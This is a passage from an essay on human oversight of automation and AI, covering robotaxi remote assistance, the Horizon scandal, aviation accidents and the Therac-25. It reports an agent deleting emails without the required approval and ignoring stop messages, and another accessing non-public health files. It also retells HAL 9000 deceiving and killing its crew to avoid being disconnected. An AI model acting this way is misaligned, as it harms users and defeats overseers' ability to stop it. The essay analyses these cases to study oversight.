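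Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence has different weaknesses, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

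Companies can also require approval from someone more experienced. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had held an internal meeting about a series of outages, after a briefing note listed AI-assisted software changes among the contributing factors. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off such changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. There is no public measure of how many faulty changes this kind of sign-off catches.

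A senior reviewer may well recognise faults that a junior engineer would miss, but her time is limited. If she needed 20 minutes to read a change properly and received 30 a day, reading them alone would take ten hours. AI tools increase the number of changes each junior engineer can submit, so a rule like Amazon's puts the most pressure on reviewers in the teams that use the tools most.

### How many people a remote fallback needs

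When a robotaxi's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously and, according to the company, do not drive them, and the car can reject their advice.

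The average number of workers a fleet keeps busy depends on three quantities. If there are *N* cars, each sends *r* requests an hour, and each request takes *t* minutes, then

workers busy = *N* × *r* × *t* / 60

If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help once an hour, they keep 1,000 × 1 × 1 / 60, or about 17, people busy. If each car needs that help every five minutes, *r* rises to 12 and the number of people rises to 200.

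A company would hire more than 17 people for the first case, because requests sometimes bunch together. If the cars need help independently of each other, the bunches are small. More than 25 cars would need help at once only about 2% of the time, so a staff of 25 would look generous, and months of ordinary service would confirm that impression.

Now suppose something makes every car request help after every five minutes of driving. The cars at first send 200 requests a minute, but the 25 workers can answer only 25. A waiting car cannot send another request, so the queue stops growing once only 125 cars are moving, because they send 25 requests a minute. Of the other 875 cars, 25 are getting an answer and 850 are stopped in the road waiting for a worker, each for about 34 minutes.

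Even a staff of 50, twice as many as the company normally needs, would leave three-quarters of the fleet at a standstill. Sharing a small team among many cars is economical only because the cars normally need help at different times. Anything that affects them all at once, such as a storm, a faulty update or a blackout, removes that advantage.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended the service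 and told its cars to pull over.

Waymo told the state regulator in a later filing that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of almost two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it must refer to stops because only 829 cars operated in the area.

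According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems, but that their requests for confirmation increased as it continued into the evening. This fallback had worked in smaller outages and for the first hours of this one before it became overloaded.

The backup for stranded cars was overloaded as well. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer. People had to move at least 63 cars by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a company representative who told the regulator that stalled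 cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances."

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign that the cars' software had failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The staffing arithmetic supports his view. It was reasonable for each car to wait for confirmation, but the result was unacceptable because hundreds did so at once. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Bryant Walker Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order, and answering each car's question separately does not help with that.

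Waymo did not publish how many remote workers were on duty that day, but it reported 70 two months later. If all 70 had served only those 829 cars, and each request had taken a minute, they would have fallen behind once the cars averaged more than one request every 12 minutes. A car crossing a blacked-out district can reach several dark traffic signals in that time.

The company's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request remote help. Wang reports that in a regional blackout the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so cars at dark junctions do not need to contact a remote worker. One person's decision replaces thousands of separate answers, which removes the queue. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car, and somebody has to recognise the event and have a suitable instruction ready.

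Information about routine operation is harder to get. In 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Without the request rate, outsiders cannot tell how close a remote team normally runs to its limit, how much of a robotaxi's good safety record depends on human answers, or how often those answers are wrong. In at least one case, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

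### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A fallback can also fail because the people meant to take over have become worse at the task. The best-known field evidence on deskilling by AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. It comes from four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer.

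After the software arrived at the end of 2021, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used it, so the same doctors did some examinations with AI and others without it. The researchers compared the examinations without AI with those from the three months before the software arrived.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
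| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the centres around the same time could have caused the drop. Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose 74% after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture,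 and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period.

The last row of the table gives some support to these objections. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Heavier workloads or healthier patients would explain a fall in both groups, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

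Randomised trials have usually found that AI increases adenoma detection, but they are not conclusive, because a typical trial compares examinations with and without the software after doctors have started using it. If using the software makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, the trial will show a benefit even when doctors using it find no more than they did before it was introduced.

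Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, while lost skill would need retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for longer, include doctors who never used the software, and keep the workload steady.

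## Accidents and near misses

Accident investigators use flight recorders, logs and interviews to reconstruct what one person saw and did in the minutes before a failure, details that records of routine use rarely preserve. Most of the best-documented cases involve automation that followed fixed rules, but the questions are the same as for AI systems: whether a person noticed the failure, judged it correctly and could act in the time available.

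### An overdose that the maker called impossible

The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) introduced in 1983, treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to strike a metal target and pass through a filter before it reached the patient. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that cut the beam when parts were in the wrong position, but AECL relied mostly on software for this protection in the Therac-25.

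*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died of their injuries. No official body investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so the 1993 paper is the closest thing to an inquiry.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 apparently left out software errors, according to Computing Cases, a teaching site. The analysis still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. By the 3/*p* rule, supporting that number through testing would have required 300 billion treatments without a failure. In June 1985, a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked AECL whether the machine could have overdosed a patient, and the company replied three days later that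 it could not.

On 21 March 1986, a radiation therapy machine operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor back to correct it. The magnets that steered the beam took about eight seconds to set. If an operator finished editing within that time, the software missed part of the change and left the machine in a dangerous mixture of the two modes. Experienced operators were more likely than beginners to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

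The operator's screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual explained only as "dose input 2", and a dose far below the one she had ordered. The machine had paused, and she could continue by pressing a single key. She had done this after many harmless pauses, which sometimes came dozens of times a day. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear that the patient was in pain and trying to get up. She pressed the key, and he received a second dose.

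Each burst of radiation lasted less than a second, so nobody could have stopped the first. The operator could have prevented the second, but everything she could see indicated an underdose. AECL's engineers failed to reproduce the fault, repeated that an overdose was impossible and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into service. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts that on 11 April, with the same operator at the controls, the machine overdosed a second patient, who died three weeks later.

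This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which AECL's engineers had not managed to do. People eventually caught this failure, but they needed time and access to the machine, and they had to question the manufacturer's assurances.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks cut the beam, so the error only blew fuses. In 1987 AECL added a circuit to the Therac-25 that shut off the beam after one pulse if it detected unsafe radiation. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safeguard against both software errors and hardware faults. Like the Simplex architecture, it works because it does not rely on the software being right or on the operator knowing that the software is wrong.

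### Horizon and the missing money

Subpostmasters, the self-employed managers of UK Post Office branches, had plenty of time to notice that the accounting software was wrong but no power to correct it. The technology company Fujitsu supplied the software, called Horizon. When it recorded more cash than a branch had, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference. Many called the helpline and were told that nobody else had the problem. Some paid the shortfall from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, and their signatures later became evidence of false accounting.

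According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon computer system. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010. *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, from infolaw, describes her defence's repeated requests for more information about the system. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It said the Post Office had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing, while withholding the material they would have needed.

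The judges also saw that each conviction helped sustain the error, because "the asserted reliability of Horizon was, on the face of it, reinforced". In software testing terms, the Post Office had a faulty oracle, meaning a flawed way of judging whether Horizon's output was correct. Each false shortfall that ended in a conviction counted as a theft that Horizon had correctly detected, so the system appeared more reliable as its errors accumulated.

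Even a very reliable system can be wrong in half of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches file monthly accounts, or 120,000 a year, and the software invents a shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts, which makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers also cause 12 real ones, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, although the software is right 99.99% of the time. The likelihood that a shortfall is real depends on how common thefts are relative to software errors, and a general belief that computers usually work is no evidence of that ratio.

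### The presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, partly out of concern that sound prosecutions could fail on a technicality. The Post Office had wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette, and it later prosecuted subpostmasters under the presumption.

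Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on reform, explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it must prove that it was working. In practice, a subpostmaster could say that the figures were wrong, but the error logs that would have supported her belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

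On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment by Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, to abolish the presumption. The government offered new court rules instead.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The party relying on the computer shows that it worked properly |
| Presumption, since 2000 | The other party first shows that it may not have |
| Chakrabarti's amendment | The court must be reasonably satisfied that the evidence is reliable, unless nobody challenges it or reasonably could |
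| Government's plan | The presumption stays, with more disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue |

The minister, Alison Levitt, said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases, and warned that defence lawyers would demand proof for every camera and phone (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). Prosecutors in a rape case might need a statement about a messaging platform from a foreign company that British police cannot compel to give one. She also said that some respondents to the consultation blamed the Horizon convictions on the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence, not on the presumption.

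Her first argument is strong against a return to section 69 but weaker against a narrower rule. The ministry had already suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances or an automated fraud alert, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages and video. That would exclude most of the 90%. Levitt objected that Chakrabarti's wording would still cover body-worn video, which is a reason to improve the wording. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, notes that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal justice systems still function.

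Her second argument supports better disclosure, but disclosure and the presumption work together. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. Levitt replied that the burden of proof would move to the prosecution once the defendant raised a real issue. Her reply answers Kidron's question only if the planned rules give the defendant enough information to raise such an issue.

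Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after Levitt promised to ask for the rules quickly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists a discussion of hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, but the discussion's stated aim was to encourage compliance with existing conditions. The committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They leave the parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. Seven months after the debate, the presumption remained and those parts still lacked the promised safeguards.

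The ministry wants any reform to cover algorithms and AI. A language model has no fixed fault in its code that an expert could point to in court. It may give a false answer while working as its developers intended, so evidence that the computer was "operating correctly" would do little to show whether the answer was true.

### Five missiles and an airliner

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received warnings from satellites. The system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He had minutes to decide and no way to inspect the computer. He told them the alarm was false. Investigators later attributed it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

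Petrov gave his reasons in interviews, including with the *Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He distrusted the satellite system, which the military had rushed into service. Operators watching for missiles by other means saw none, although he had been instructed to rely on the computer. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had thought the odds were about even.

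His reasoning holds up better than even odds suggest. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed an attack, false alarms would outnumber real attacks by 100 to 1. If one real attack in 100 began with as few missiles as the system reported, but half of all false alarms showed so few, the ratio for alarms of that size would be 5,000 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the small size of the attack was evidence that the reliability rating did not take into account, which made it a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense.

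The story relies heavily on what Petrov remembered years later. People also dispute how close the world came to war, since his superiors and the ground radars stood between his report and any decision to launch. His intervention made the false alarm easier to dismiss, but nobody can establish that a different report would have started a war.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft accurately, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from its data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, found from the recorded data that the airliner climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sent a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding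 up towards the ship. One had also linked it with a military code, probably by picking up the signal of another aircraft at the airport it had left.

Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and he had received warnings about Iranian F-14 fighters. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the navy had faulted the *Stark*'s captain for not defending the ship. The approaching aircraft did not answer radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner would not have monitored.

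Fogarty's inquiry attributed the misreading largely to stress and to people unconsciously fitting the data to what they expected. The system's data were accurate, but the display made them easier to misread. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude from a smaller display at intervals and compare the numbers, which was difficult for a busy crew.

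Petrov thought a real attack would look different, which inclined him to doubt the warning. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack, which inclined them to see the aircraft as a threat. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that the data did not force the decision to fire. However, Carlson's ship was not in the gun battle, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from his judgement and how much from his calmer circumstances.

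### Handover in a storm

On 1 June 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, had to take control without warning while the captain was on his rest break. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

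The aircraft was still flying normally. Holding its attitude and engine power would have kept it safe while the crew worked out what had happened, and usable speed readings returned within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It struck the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

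France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the handover, and the instrument readings made little sense without knowledge of what had happened before.

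Neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Like the drivers who had a hand on the wheel before they looked at the road, the pilot took the controls almost at once but did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

### An override with a time limit

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its most dangerous fault with two switches between their seats, which cut power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS used one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, pausing each time the pilot trimmed it up again.

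Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after MCAS, an automated flight control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know it existed. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. They never used the cutout switches that would have stopped MCAS from moving the tail. Boeing had classed the fault as a form of runaway trim, for which pilots had a memorised procedure, but a runaway normally moves the tail continuously, while MCAS moved it intermittently.

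Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a pilot would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report said that a company test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's tests had simulated the nose-down commands without the other alarms that the same sensor fault would cause. In both accidents, the control column shook and the airspeed readings disagreed from shortly after take-off.

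The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019 with 157 people on board, knew about MCAS because Boeing had issued instructions after the first accident. Within about a minute of its first activation, they cut power to the motor that moved the tail. By then the tail had moved a long way and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still near take-off power. Air pressure on the tail made the backup, a hand-turned wheel, too hard to move. The pilots switched the motor back on, apparently to trim the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

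The second crash exposes a gap in rules that require only that an override exist. The switch stopped the fault but also disabled the motor that the pilots needed to undo the fault's effects. Anyone specifying such a control has to state how late a person can use it and still recover, under the loads and alarms that come with the failure.

### Who took the blame in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, a television programme was playing on her phone and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

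| Time before impact | What the car's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classed it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | Changed the classification repeatedly and discarded the object's earlier path each time |
| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

Uber had added the delay to prevent needless hard braking, on the assumption that the operator would deal with an emergency, but the alert sounded too late for any operator to help. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. At 19 metres a second, the car covered about 23 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at 7 m/s² over that distance could not have stopped the car, but would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15.

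An attentive operator could still have acted earlier, without an alert, and the police called the crash entirely avoidable. The NTSB named the inattention of the operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of the risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to counter the complacency that automation causes. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

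In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control, while the technology's reputation survives. She calls the operator's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Her two main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and Air France 447, in which commentators focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

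The concept helps explain who gets blamed more than it helps decide how much blame a person deserves. Vasquez neglected the one task she was there to do, and many operators in the same job did not. But vigilance experiments since the 1940s had given Uber good reason to expect lapses from someone who sits alone watching a system that seldom fails. Her fault does not reduce the company's, because the crash would not have happened as it did without both.

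Horizon fits the concept almost perfectly, because the subpostmasters had no control over the software and in most cases had done nothing wrong. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting them in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, and a police investigation into the scandal is still under way. In the March debate, Lord Beamish (Kevan Jones) said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program. He complained that the Post Office was still arguing that "the computer cannot be wrong", according to Parallel Parliament.

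Blame does not always stay with the operator. After the second MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide and public attention moved to Boeing, because two accidents with the same cause within five months were harder to blame on the crews than a single accident would have been. However, US prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, who was acquitted.

### Agents that nobody stopped in time

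In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company did not notice until August. For at least a month, the ability to stop the agent or revoke its access was useless because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. Pilots and drivers know they are in a moving vehicle, but the only trace of an agent's mistake may be a line in a log. Oversight therefore depends on a person or another program reading the log promptly.

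In February 2026, TechCrunch reported a smaller incident. Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without asking. She noticed at once and sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer it was working on and ended the process there. This is Yue's own account, which TechCrunch could not independently verify.

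Yue thought the cause was the size of her real inbox, which was much larger than the test inbox on which the agent had behaved well for weeks. As the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could handle, the software condensed the earlier part, and her instruction to wait apparently disappeared. If so, her two safeguards, the rule about approval and the order to stop, were only text for the model to process. The control that worked was outside the agent. Her trust had also grown on an easier task than the one that mattered, much as the Volvo drivers' trust grew over half an hour of clear road.

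### Interventions that leave no report

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew overrode MCAS with the cut-out switches and landed safely in Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned faulty airspeed and altitude readings but not the shaking control column or the switches. Engineers cleared the aircraft to fly the next morning. If the aircraft had not crashed, hardly anyone would have learned about the successful override.

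Investigators open files mainly when someone has failed, so those files can't be used to estimate how often people succeed. Suppose 1,000 crews face a dangerous sensor fault and 990 recover. The ten accident reports will all describe crews that failed, although 99% recovered. The BEA examined more than a dozen similar losses of airspeed readings on Airbus aircraft that occurred before Flight 447, and none had ended in a crash. Voluntary reporting schemes, such as the one NASA has run for American aviation since 1976, record some of these successes, but people report only what they noticed and thought worth writing down.

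Famous rescues create the opposite bias because they overrepresent successful overrides. Petrov became known because he was right. An officer who dismissed a correct warning during an exercise, or a nurse who replaced a correct dose with a wrong one that did little harm, gets no comparable attention in the literature. Case reports can show that a type of failure is possible and explain how it happens, but neither the catch rate nor the false override rate can be calculated from them.

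Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of anaesthesia cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

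A fair assessment of an operator's decision has to account for the uncertainty and time pressure at the moment it was made. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's reliance on a gut feeling would look negligent. Rogers would have saved his ship if the aircraft over the Gulf had been an F-14 on an attack run. Investigators can occasionally measure how much these conditions matter. After birds disabled both engines of Captain Chesley Sullenberger's airliner in January 2009 and he landed it on the Hudson River, the NTSB had pilots in a simulator try to return to an airport. Several succeeded when they turned back immediately. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt ended in a crash.

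## Fictional accounts of machine failure

Novelists and film-makers imagined failed overrides long before psychologists measured them. A storyteller decides when the machine fails, what the people know and whether they survive, so a story is not evidence of how often these things happen. But its plot depends on assumptions about backups, diagnosis and control, and readers can test whether those assumptions are true.

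### A computer with a perfect record

The best-known story about machine failure is *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke also wrote the novel. A computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are hibernating.

1. HAL tells an interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake and that all of them are "foolproof and incapable of error".
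2. HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit, which helps keep the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman brings the unit inside, and tests find nothing wrong with it.
3. A twin 9000 computer at Mission Control indicates that HAL is mistaken.
4. HAL attributes the disagreement to human error.
5. The astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL in what they think is private. HAL reads their lips, kills Poole and the three sleepers, and locks Bowman out of the ship.
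6. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules by hand.

*Evil AI @ The Movies* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2007) calls HAL's opening claim the most unreasonable in the history of AI research. Even a perfect record can show only that errors are rare.

HAL's explanation in step 4 makes even the record worthless as evidence of reliability. HAL adds that similar disagreements have come up before and that the cause "has always been due to human error". The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity plays this line in an episode on the film. If people always get the blame for a disagreement, a 9000 computer will have a perfect record whether it errs once in a million decisions or once in ten. The Post Office protected Horizon's reputation in much the same way when it treated false shortfalls as thefts.

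HAL is in one sense right about human error. In the novel, officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, which conflicted with its basic task of reporting information accurately. But an astronaut deciding whether to believe a prediction needs to know whether it is correct, and a wrong prediction is still wrong if an official caused the mistake.

*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) reprints a chapter that the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote for *HAL's Legacy*, a 1990s essay collection. Dennett considers the claim that HAL is infallible the weakest point in Clarke's story. The name HAL comes from "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut that usually works but can fail.

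Chess shows why a program needs short cuts. With about 35 legal moves each turn, there are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 million billion, ways to play the next ten moves. A program that examined 200 million positions a second would take more than five months to check them all, so it has to skip most of them and will occasionally skip one that matters. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's remark from the 1940s that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". That is too strong for small closed worlds such as checkers, where a program can play without error, but it applies to HAL, which has to run a ship and talk to its crew.

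In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Poole has stopped checking what HAL tells him. When they play chess, HAL announces a forced checkmate but names one of the squares wrongly. Poole looks at the board, agrees and resigns. He was losing anyway, and Kubrick may not have intended the mistake, but people in experiments also stop checking a machine that has been right every time so far.

### Two computers that disagree

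In *2001*, either HAL or the test equipment is wrong. According to LitCharts' study guide to the novel, Bowman suspects HAL's fault predictor, while Poole thinks the test equipment is more likely to be at fault. Either could be right, depending on how reliable HAL is.

Suppose HAL checks a million such units and 1% of them are about to fail. HAL detects all 10,000, and the crew's tests miss 1% of those, or 100. Suppose HAL also raises a false alarm for one sound unit in 1,000, which makes 990. There are then 1,090 cases in which HAL predicts a failure and the tests find nothing, and HAL is wrong in 91% of them. If HAL raises a false alarm for only one sound unit in a million, it is wrong in about 1% of such cases. The crew can't settle the dispute without first assuming how far they can trust HAL, which is the question they are trying to answer.

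HAL proposes putting the unit back and waiting for it to fail. This is a good test because the prediction has a deadline. If the unit still works after 72 hours, HAL was wrong, and if it fails, the crew lose contact with Earth only until they replace it. But HAL also runs the ship's fault reports, so the test would have needed an instrument that HAL could not influence. In the novel, HAL breaks the connection with Earth and then reports the failure it had predicted.

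The twin computer on Earth is a form of redundancy. Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)*, another study guide, points out the crew's predicament when two supposedly fail-proof machines disagree. Lecture notes from Florida State University explain that if two modules give different outputs, engineers know that one is wrong but not which. With three modules, they can take a vote, because the one that disagrees is more likely to be wrong than the other two together.

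Ravishankar Iyer's chapter on fault tolerance in Stork's *HAL's Legacy* (1998) takes its title from HAL's boast, but engineers in that field assume that parts will fail. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991) trace it back to John von Neumann, who asked how to build reliable computers from unreliable components. Voting is one answer. If three computers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

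3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 decisions. But if a tenth of each computer's errors come from a design fault that all three share, the majority is wrong about once in 800.

If the crew count their own tests as a third vote, HAL loses two to one, but faulty test equipment could make both votes against it wrong. The twin on Earth presumably works from data that Discovery sends back, including the test results.

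The twin also shares HAL's design and would probably have repeated any mistake in it, so its agreement would have been weak evidence that HAL was right. Its disagreement is more informative, because two identical computers with the same data should reach the same answer. One of them must therefore have a hardware fault or different information. The novel's explanation fits, because HAL had to keep a secret from the crew, while the twin was on Earth and had no crew.

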